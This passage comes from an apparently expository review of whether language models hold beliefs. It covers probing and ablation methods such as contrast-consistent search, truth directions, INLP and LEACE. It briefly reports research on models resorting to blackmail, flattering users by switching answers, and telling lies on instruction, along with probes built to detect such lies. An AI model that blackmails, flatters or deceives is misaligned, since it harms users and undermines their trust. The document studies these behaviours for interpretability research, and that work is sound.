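Uniformity could let researchers extend a probe from subjects where they know the answers to subjects where they don't, such as what a model thinks about a job applicant. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic, since a representation that was different for every topic would be of little use to an interpreter even if the model kept track of the truth. Uniformity alone is no sign of belief, because a direction that marked sentences in the past tense could work equally well for chemistry and history.

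### Use and the umbrella

The use criterion requires the model to use the representation as a belief when it produces its output. This is harder to test than the use of a grammatical feature. If an experimenter changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to output "is" than "are" as the next word. Changing a belief has no such fixed effect, because its effect depends on everything else the model is doing.

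Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the use criterion with an imagined experiment. A prompt says that it is raining, that you don't want to get wet, and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella because it will keep you dry. The experimenter then takes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes it towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it gives at least some temporary protection, this is evidence that the representation satisfies the criterion.

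The choice of the newspaper matters because a push that merely disrupted the computation might as easily have led the model to recommend the apple or produce nonsense. The newspaper is a sensible choice for someone who still wants to stay dry and still thinks newspapers give some shelter, but no longer thinks umbrellas do. An experimenter could also change the user's goal to getting soaked. Putting up an umbrella would normally defeat that goal, but after the push the model should no longer advise against it.

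In the example, the sentence about umbrellas isn't in the prompt, so the run contains no activation for it. An experimenter would have to add the sentence to the prompt or find where the model recalls the fact while reading the question. The second option would be the better test because it would show that the model uses the fact without a reminder.

Use alone is also insufficient, because states that aren't beliefs can meet it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four criteria to representations of emotion in language models. Use has the strongest support, since intervening on these representations changes how often models resort to blackmail or flattery. Support for coherence is partial, uniformity is not yet established, and accuracy has no direct analogue, because an emotion isn't true or false in the way a claim is.

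### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) had already proposed three criteria for saying that a model represents a property of its input, such as whether a noun is singular. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

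Her main contribution is to make each of them testable. For information, she relies on a result that links a probe's errors to what the activations contain:

information in the activations ≥ uncertainty about the label − the probe's average loss

If half the statements in a set are true, the uncertainty about a statement's truth label is one bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about truth.

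To test use, the experimenter ablates the information. The ablation should make every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. The model's output must then get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model completes "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. Removing number information should bring both closer to 50%. If the model instead switched to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its performance might suffer, but it would still be distinguishing singular from plural.

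We can test for misrepresentation by correcting the activation and checking whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation to mark the word as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. We could apply the same test to the false claim that medieval scholars thought the Earth was flat. If a model repeats the claim because its truth feature marks the claim as true, correcting the feature should correct the answer. If the feature already marks the claim as false, the answer must have another cause.

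Herrmann and Levinstein say that their accuracy and use criteria correspond to Harding's information and use criteria. They consider her misrepresentation criterion redundant, because anything that represents truth can assign a claim the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops it, and objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. On her account, activations might represent a property in one task but not in another, which makes it harder to explain what a model does in general.

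Information and accuracy don't match exactly, though. Imagine that a feature puts true claims at one end of a direction and false claims at the other, but the later layers treat the false end as true. A probe trained on correct labels would score 100%, yet the model would be wrong every time. An intervention is needed to find out which end the model treats as true, because the probe cannot show this.

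Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same two elements in philosophical theories of mental content. Information-based theories explain a state by what it correlates with, and they work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use-based theories explain a state by its effects, but often don't determine what it represents. Philosophers therefore increasingly appeal to both. Chalmers observes that probing relies on information, sometimes with use as a check.

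### Three imagined features

Three imagined features show how the criteria can come apart:

- The unread feature marks every claim correctly in every subject, but no later computation responds to it.
- The patchy feature steers the model's answers and advice, but it is unreliable in some subjects and lies along different directions in different ones.
- The consensus feature marks whether a claim is widely accepted. It works the same way in every subject, and the model relies on it in answers and advice.

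The table gives each of them invented marks from 0 to 1, along with the average and the product of those marks.

| Feature | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unread | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Patchy | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Consensus | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how to combine the criteria. A simple average ranks the unread feature above the patchy one, even though the unread feature does nothing. If use has weight w and the other three criteria share the rest equally, the unread feature scores 1 − w, and the patchy feature scores higher once w exceeds about 0.37. With a pass mark of 0.7, the unread feature would still count as a belief whenever w was 0.3 or less.

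There are good reasons to reject those weightings. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the four criteria as requirements, and they define an internal representation of truth as a tag that the model uses, with other information, to decide what to output. The unread feature doesn't meet that definition. They also value accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success, and a feature that affects nothing cannot explain any success, however accurate it is. Multiplying the marks captures this dependence on use better than averaging them, because a zero for use makes the whole score zero.

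Even if the model doesn't use the feature, people could still use it to check facts, but it would not help them predict what the model will do.

Multiplication gives the patchy feature a score of only 0.06, which is too low. If the feature is reliable about cities and the model uses it to plan routes, we could reasonably say that the model has beliefs about cities, even if the feature fails on medicine. A single score for the whole feature hides this, so it would be better to score the feature separately for each subject.

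The consensus feature does best on both calculations, but it is also the most problematic of the three. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) worry about this kind of substitute for truth and give "widely believed by experts" as one example. Only claims whose truth and popularity differ, such as common misconceptions, can distinguish a feature that tracks consensus from one that tracks truth.

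Suppose the model's answers follow the consensus feature on misconceptions too. They state that medieval scholars thought the Earth was flat, and the model's inferences and book recommendations rely on that claim. The feature may then be the model's belief after all, since a person who believes whatever most people believe still has beliefs about the Earth, not only about public opinion. What the feature represents depends on how the model uses it. If it governs answers to "What do most people think?" but not to "What is the case?", it represents popularity. If it governs advice in which only the facts matter, the model is treating popularity as truth. If it governs both and the two uses cannot be separated, there may be no definite answer. Harding allows that when an experimenter cannot change the information about one property without changing the information about another, it may be indeterminate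 which property the activations represent.

### A misinformed model

The same example shows a problem with the accuracy criterion. If the model believes the flat-Earth story, a probe that reads its belief accurately should output "true". A researcher who grades probes against the historical facts will mark that output as an error and prefer a probe that finds the unread feature. Testing accuracy on misconceptions can thus lead researchers to miss the model's false beliefs.

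The difficulty is worse for an imagined model trained only on carefully prepared falsehoods. It has learned that umbrellas attract rain, so it advises everyone to leave them at home, and all its other advice is consistent with this. It seems to have beliefs, and most of them are false. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise this problem and say that, because people choose a model's training data, we could act as Descartes's demon, the imaginary being that deceives someone about everything.

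They consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but reject this for most models because reasonableness is harder to test and explains success less well. They accept that it might be better for models trained on specially prepared data. For ordinary models, they require accuracy only on questions where we have good grounds to expect true beliefs. Once researchers can reliably find true beliefs, they can extend the method to false ones. Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion from behavior. If a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, this suggests a false belief. If the answer changes with the prompt, the model may be making different judgements at different times.

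This reply works if we treat accuracy as a way to find the right feature, not as part of what makes it a belief. A researcher could locate the feature using facts such as the capital of France, then read it on misconceptions without correcting the results. For the thoroughly deceived model, the researcher would need labels based on the claims in its training data. But those labels would favor a feature that tracks consensus, so the researcher would have to look at how the model uses the feature to tell whether it took the claims as true or only recorded that its sources made them.

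### Uniformity and the choice of tools

Herrmann and Levinstein say that what counts as highly uniform will change as methods improve. For example, probes tend to work better at later layers for logically complex sentences, which looks like a lack of uniformity with today's simple probes. If a future theory predicted which layer to probe for each sentence, the same model would count as highly uniform. But whether a model believes that salt dissolves in water should not depend on which probes researchers have invented.

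They answer that the criterion stays the same, since it always requires a method that works across subjects, and only the available methods change. This fairly describes what makes a representation useful to researchers, but it implies that low uniformity doesn't prove a lack of belief. They accept that a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation.

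Suppose truth lies along one direction for chemistry and another for geography. A related question, which depends less on our tools, is whether the model can combine a claim about salt with a claim about the Dead Sea to reach a conclusion that requires both. If changing either feature changes the conclusion as it should, the later layers are treating the two alike, and the separation matters mainly to people building probes. If the two never combine, the model itself keeps the two domains separate. This is Stich's test of whether a state can take part freely in inference, and it gives a better reason to care about uniformity than convenience does.

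### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede object that a representation could meet all four criteria and still not be a belief. It could be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls an acceptance: treating a claim as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. For example, a nurse who handles every blood sample as if it were infected doesn't believe that they all are. Her assumption still guides what she does, applies across many situations and has to be reasonably consistent.

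Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what changes them. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. If the nurse learns that a sample is only colored water, her belief about it changes. If someone replaces the sharp needles with safe ones, she may become less careful without changing her belief about the blood. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to detect such differences, and that designing a suitable dataset would itself be a research task.

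They are right about a probe tested on a list of true and false sentences, but a researcher can also probe the same claim while changing the stakes in one set of prompts and the evidence in another. In the two-coordinate example, the truth coordinate *a* behaved as a belief should. It stayed at −1 when the prompt asked for facts, and only the weight k changed. If *a* moved when the stakes rose without new evidence, the feature would look more like an acceptance. The experimenter would also have to prevent the model from reasoning longer when more was at stake, because extra reasoning could legitimately change the belief.

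Behavior alone would often miss this distinction, since a changed belief and a changed willingness to act on the same belief can produce the same answer. The objection is therefore a reason to use probes in varied contexts rather than give them up. Friedman and Duede mention one reason this test isn't decisive either. On some accounts, a person's beliefs are fragmented, so different contexts bring out different ones. If so, a feature that varies with context might still be a belief.

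### Starting from behavior

Friedman and Duede go further and say that research should start with behavior across many contexts. They would vary the model's instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see. In one experiment they describe, researchers asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics, then checked whether the models chose disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models debated or read about an issue, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

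They also borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet, and scientists studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. The scientists realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly occurred during communication, while signals from prey covered a small area. When they tried signals that covered a small area, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

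Herrmann and Levinstein hold the opposite view, that behavior provides too little evidence. Recent work supports Friedman and Duede on this point. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, identifies a model's beliefs by checking whether it answers related questions consistently, and larger models pass these checks more often. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether models' decisions are coherent when they screen for kidney disease, play Werewolf (a game of hidden roles) and forecast the results of social science experiments. It concludes that, at least in such settings, belief is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models will do.

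But consistent behavior doesn't reveal which internal feature produces it, and Friedman and Duede accept that a model's internal mechanisms are still worth studying. The fish example suggests that researchers could begin with claims on which a model's answers, advice and choice of tools agree across many contexts, then look for the activations that all of these depend on. Training a probe on true and false sentences starts with the activations instead, and may find a feature that none of this behavior depends on.

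## What decoding studies establish

Researchers can use a probe to test accuracy, coherence and uniformity without changing anything in the model, and they have run such tests since 2022. The results are strong for simple facts, mixed for logically related sentences, and weakest when the kind of task or prompt changes.

### Accuracy on settled facts

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran an influential early test in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They collected 6,084 true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, and ran them through Meta's OPT-6.7B model. They trained their probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five of the subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning patterns specific to one subject.

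Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and added a set of statements about capitals. Their probes classified 69% to 97% of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer. Accuracy was highest for the capitals, partly because they overlapped with the cities used in training.

Probes perform better on newer models. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports that both linear and non-linear probes of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reach an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements. The non-linear probe's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 across these statements and three harder question sets, including TruthfulQA.

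Probes do less well on answers that the model itself has written. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to trivia questions from Llama-3.1-8B, and 55% of them were right. A probe trained on simple statements classified 80% of the answers as true, and 64% of those were right. So the probe classified as true about 93% of the right answers, but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

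Accuracy is still the best supported of the three criteria, at least for short statements of well-known fact. However, the high scores don't show whether the probes detect that a statement is true or that it is popular.

### Contrast-consistent search

A researcher who needs labels can only train a probe on statements whose truth people already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method without labels, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives the two sentences the scores p⁺ and p⁻, the loss for the pair, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

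(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first square is zero when the scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by giving every sentence 0.5, so the second square penalizes scores near 0.5. The loss is 0.25 for scores of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that training therefore pushes the scores towards 0 and 1 however uncertain the model is. At best, the method can show what a model believes but not how strongly.

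The loss has no term for truth, so a probe that gave 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one would have a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by standardizing the activations of affirmative and negated sentences separately, so that both groups had the same average and spread. They reported accuracy above 80% on many question sets, but average accuracy was 62.1% for GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

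When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B, the probes had a low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In two of the three layers they tested, the probe detected negation despite the standardizing. In the last layer, it gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Farquhar and colleagues that for any probe of this kind there is an arbitrary one with the same loss, so a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth.

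### Negated sentences

For their best-known result, Levinstein and Herrmann turned statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" and tested the supervised probes on the new sentences. About half of these were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The table shows the probes' range of accuracy across three late layers.

| Subject | Affirmative statements | Negated statements, no negations in the added training data | Negated statements, with negations from the other subject in training |
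|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the researchers also trained the probes on the affirmative versions of the test statements, but this hardly helped.

An accuracy of 37% is more informative than one of 50% because it means the probe's scores still tracked truth, but mostly with the sign reversed. That would happen if the probe measured whether the words in a sentence belong together, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together with or without "not".

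Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such failures with two directions instead of one. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. An activation is then roughly

h = average + t·g + t·n·q

Here g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction along which true and false swap places when the sentence contains "not". Moving from a false statement to a true one changes the activation by 2(g + q) if the statements are affirmative and by 2(g − q) if they are negated.

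Suppose a researcher trains a probe on affirmative statements by subtracting the average false activation from the average true one. Its weights will be proportional to g + q. On negated statements, the gap between its scores for true and false is then proportional to

(g + q)·(g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

The probe still works on negated statements if g is longer than q. If they are equally long, its accuracy is at chance, and if q is longer, it misclassifies most negated statements.

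The direction q may have little to do with truth. For statements about which country a city is in, t·n is +1 whenever the city and country match, so it is the same for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". A model could record that match because the two names often occur together. To represent a statement's position along g, the model must also account for the "not".

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked both directions across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and g for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers g accounted for more than q. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities behaved as the formula predicts. In layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements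 was close to 0, meaning they scored almost all false statements above true ones, while in the middle layers they worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions appears at one stage of the model's processing and is not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

The choice of layer can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last few layers of a 60-layer model. The model also seems to matter. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six subjects in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The trend is encouraging, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so some of the successes could have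 been slight.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* instead trains new probes on the negated sentences. Its non-linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did as well on negated statements as on the originals. The information was present in the model, and earlier probes failed to detect it because their weights were fitted to affirmative sentences.

Even a perfect result of this kind satisfies only part of the coherence criterion, because AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not their values. If a probe gave every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.6, its AUROC would be 1, but its scores for a claim and its negation would add up to 1.5 rather than 1.

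### Compound sentences and context

Bao and colleagues also joined simple statements with "and" and "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the simple statements worked on both kinds of compound, though less well on "or" statements about animals, chemical elements and translations. This modestly supports coherence, since the training data contained no compounds.

Beliefs should also respond to evidence. If a prompt says that four children are playing in some water, the claim that they are wet should become more probable, but a string of random characters in place of that description should not change the claim's probability. Schouten and colleagues tested both expectations in Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and in OLMo-7B. For answers to school science questions, the average output of one probe on the smaller Llama-2 model was 0.50 when the answer appeared alone, 0.78 after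 premises that supported it, and 0.24 after premises that contradicted it.

The probe's score responded to the real premises as a belief would, but it moved about as far in response to irrelevant text. Premises with their letters replaced by random characters moved the score 1.04 times as far as the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as far. Training the probe on prompts that included premises reduced these figures to 0.52 and 0.58, which are still large for text that has no bearing on the answer.

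Bao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they put worked examples with wrong answers into the prompt, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified the final answer almost as well as when all the examples were right. The newer model may explain the difference, but the studies also measured different things. Bao and colleagues measured AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores and so stays the same if irrelevant text raises or lowers every score by the same amount. Schouten and colleagues measured how much the scores moved.

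The evidence for coherence is therefore moderate. In recent models, probes usually classify negations and simple compound statements correctly. There is much less evidence that their scores obey the rules of probability or stay the same when only irrelevant features change.

### New subjects, tasks and prompts

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test of uniformity. It used definitional, factual, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical statements, with the ethical ones contrasting acceptable and unacceptable behavior. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a linear probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the other four.

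The same probes almost completely failed to detect two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One kind was flattery. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. Some of these answers may not have been lies. A stranger with a doctorate in mathematics is a reasonable source on a mathematical question, so the model's belief, if it has one, may have changed along with its answer.

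In the other test, the prompt began "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and the researchers counted true statements as lies because those statements broke the instruction. A probe that tracked truth should have ranked the statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while one that tracked whether a statement followed the instruction should have scored near 1. A result close to 0.5 fits neither, and suggests that the prompt disrupted whatever the probe was reading.

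Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the types of truth and lie together, and it did well on all of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on a single type fail to find it. But the probe could also succeed by combining narrower features. Suppose feature a₁ marks truth only in science and a₂ only in fiction, and each stays at zero elsewhere. A probe that computes a₁ + a₂ works in both subjects, even though the model has no single feature that marks truth in both. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the general direction may be a combination of this kind. A better test would be to try the probe on a subject left out of its training. Ying and colleagues also warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained probe.

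Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task instead of the subject. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. A probe trained on short counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities, whereas a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

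These failures may not all count against uniformity. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer the harder questions, and we shouldn't expect a model to represent whether a sum is true if it can't work the sum out. The result for five cities is stronger evidence against uniformity, because the AUROC of 0.82 shows that much of the information was present, but in a direction that the probe for two cities did not use.

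Poulis and colleagues also compared a statement on its own with the same statement after the question "Is the following correct?" For the simplest facts, the truth directions in the two settings were almost at right angles. But the angle between two probes can be a poor measure of how related the features are. Ying and colleagues found that the activations they studied varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so most of a probe's weights had almost no effect on its scores. When they weighted each dimension by how much the activations varied along it, the angle between two probes predicted almost perfectly how well one would do on the other's data (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary angle). Poulis and colleagues also tested directly how well probes transferred between the two settings. For simple facts, transfer dropped sharply in some layers but not in others.

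Probe accuracy also depends on spelling and style. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* adds typos, reorders clauses to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translates statements into French and Spanish. Even probes trained on the altered sentences separated true from false less well as the text became less like ordinary English. The decline was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the largest of the ten models, so the improvement with size that Bao and colleagues found for negation does not appear here. P(True), which uses the model's own output, declined as well. Heavy typos may simply stop a model from understanding a sentence, in which case the decline would not show that the model had lost any beliefs about the content. Translation is a better test because the text remains normal, and it reduced performance more than its effect on the model's ability to predict the text would suggest. Errors by the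 translation program could still have caused some of that reduction.

The evidence for uniformity is good across subjects when the statements are short and plain, but weak across levels of difficulty, forms of prompt, and situations where the model has a reason to say something false.

### How a probe can read what the model ignores

An activation holds far more information than the model needs to predict the next token. Ying and colleagues found that truth is also recorded redundantly. They trained a probe on every type of truth, then repeatedly removed the latest probe's direction from the activations and trained another. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each classified statements well across all the types. The probes' scores would be the same whether later layers responded to one of these directions, several or none.

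The probe may also compute something that the model has not computed. Suppose that an activation contains c, which is +1 if a city and a country match and −1 if they don't, and n, which is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The statement is true when c·n is +1. No weighted sum of c and n can separate true from false, because the scores of the two true cases, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), add up to zero, and so do the scores of the two false cases. The true cases therefore can't both score higher than both false ones. A neural network probe like Azaria and Mitchell's can compute the product itself. Its success would then show only that the activation contains c and n, whereas a linear probe that succeeds on all four cases shows that the activation contains something closer to their product.

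Linear probes can still memorize. Poulis and colleagues trained theirs on about 1,100 statements about cities, using activations of 4,096 numbers each. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Testing on new statements removes much of this problem, but not all of it if the same names appear in both the training and test statements.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which studied probes for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels meant nothing, the probe could succeed only by identifying words and memorizing their labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real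 task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 97% is weak evidence of how the model represents grammar. They found that linear probes were more selective than neural network probes of similar accuracy.

A researcher could build a control task for truth probes by giving each country a random label and testing the probe on new cities in the same countries. Giving each statement its own random label would not work, because nobody could predict the label of a new statement and every probe would score about 50%.

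As another check, Bao and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained their probes on its activations for statements about animals. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The original probes therefore relied on something the model learned in training, rather than extracting truth from the wording of the sentences alone. The experiment can't show whether the model learned to use it.

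Neither check helps when the labels coincide with something other than truth. Bao and colleagues accept that their probes probably capture an overlap between fact and widely held belief. Carefully chosen data can remove some of these coincidences. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, wanted a probe for flattery, in which the model agrees with a user's false claim. In 29% of their examples of honest replies, the model agrees with a user who is right. A probe that only detected agreement would mistake those examples for flattery. Similarly, a dataset for truth probes can include common misconceptions, which a probe that only detected widely held belief would mistake for truths.

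With these precautions, a good result with a linear probe shows that a particular layer and token contain information that distinguishes true statements from false ones, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A bad result shows less, since the information may be at another token or in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Neither result shows whether any later layer uses the information. Poulis and colleagues did not examine their models' outputs, and Bao and colleagues say the causal role of their directions is unclear.

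## Experiments that remove a feature

If ablating a truth feature changes a model's output, the model apparently relied on that feature, and if the output stays the same, the model apparently didn't need it. Either inference can be wrong, because the output may stay the same when some of the information about truth survives the ablation, or change because the ablation also destroyed other information. The best-tested experiments of this kind concern grammar, but the same methods and problems apply to truth.

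### Removing one direction after another

Ablating a single direction v guarantees only that a probe with weights along v will fail. A new probe may still succeed. Suppose two numbers in an activation both record, with some errors, whether a claim is true. Removing the first leaves the second. For this reason *Null It Out* (2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the step:

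1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, which contains all the directions it doesn't respond to.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations, and continue until no probe does better than always guessing the commonest label.

For a true-or-false property, each round removes one direction. For a property with 41 possible labels, a round can remove 41.

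### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to study BERT, which predicts words from the context on both sides. They chose six properties of words, including part of speech, grammatical relation (such as subject or object) and whether a word begins or ends a phrase. For each property, they trained an ordinary probe on BERT's last layer, removed the property with INLP, and had BERT predict the word from the altered activation. In the main version of the experiment, the input included the word itself, and BERT predicted it correctly 94% of the time before any removal.

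As one control, the researchers removed an equal number of random directions. As another, they gave the model the correct label for the removed property and retrained the word-prediction step. If this restored accuracy, the missing property was enough to explain the drop.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
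| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing the boundary information did not hurt the model's performance. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, but removing them had the largest effect. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero (p = 0.871). With six data points, only a very strong correlation could have been detected, so the phrase boundary result is the better evidence that a property can be decodable but unnecessary.

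Even that result applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT and removed information about phrase boundaries from earlier layers, the removal harmed predictions most in layers 5 to 7, although the harm was not large for the start of a phrase. BERT may have used the boundaries in those layers and then carried the information along. A truth feature could likewise remain in later layers after the model has used it.

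Without part-of-speech information, BERT's accuracy at predicting a hidden word fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In some sentences it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". We would expect a model that could no longer distinguish parts of speech to confuse function words with nouns and verbs. Harding's criterion of use requires this kind of evidence, which a drop in accuracy alone doesn't provide.

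The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing as many random ones did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for grammatical relations and the two sets of part-of-speech labels. This time, random removal did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties. For grammatical relations, word accuracy was 8.7% after INLP and 4.7% after random removal. By the standard of the original experiment, this is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

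### Erasure in closed form

INLP does so much damage partly because it needs many rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection based on the average activation for each label kept linear probes from recovering the label about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the rest of the activation less.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every label has the same average activation. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. A linear probe's average score for true statements equals its score for the average true activation, and the same holds for false statements. Because the usual training losses are convex, replacing each statement's score with the average score for its label never increases the average loss. If the two average activations are equal, this replacement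 gives every statement the same score, so the original probe can do no better than a constant guess.

The method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while moving the activations as little as possible. It first rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, then projects out whatever correlates with the label, and finally reverses the rescaling. For a true-or-false label, these steps reduce to one subtraction. Let d be the average true activation minus the average false one, let m be the overall average, and let C be the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activations vary together. If C has an inverse, LEACE replaces h with

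h − [u·(h − m) / (u·d)] d, where u = C⁻¹d

Ordinary ablation measures an activation's component along one direction and subtracts it along that same direction. LEACE measures along one direction, u, but subtracts along another, d, which lets it preserve more of the original activation.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used LEACE to remove three properties separately, and each removal lowered BERT's word accuracy more than random removal did. Accuracy fell to 86.8% for grammatical relations, 71.0% for the 45 part-of-speech labels and 90.2% for the 12 labels, compared with about 94% after random removal. So BERT does seem to use these properties. But removing grammatical relations with LEACE lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with 87 with INLP in the original study.

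The choice of method can also change where a property seems to matter most. The experiments in *LEACE* erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and hurt the model's predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11.

### Complete and selective removal

A removal has to be complete, so that a fresh probe trained on the altered activations can no longer recover the property. It also has to be selective, so that other information survives. (Selectivity in this sense is different from Hewitt and Liang's measure for probes.)

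Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, scored both conditions from 0 to 1. If a probe assigns the probability p to one of two values after a removal, the completeness of the removal is

1 − 2|p − 0.5|

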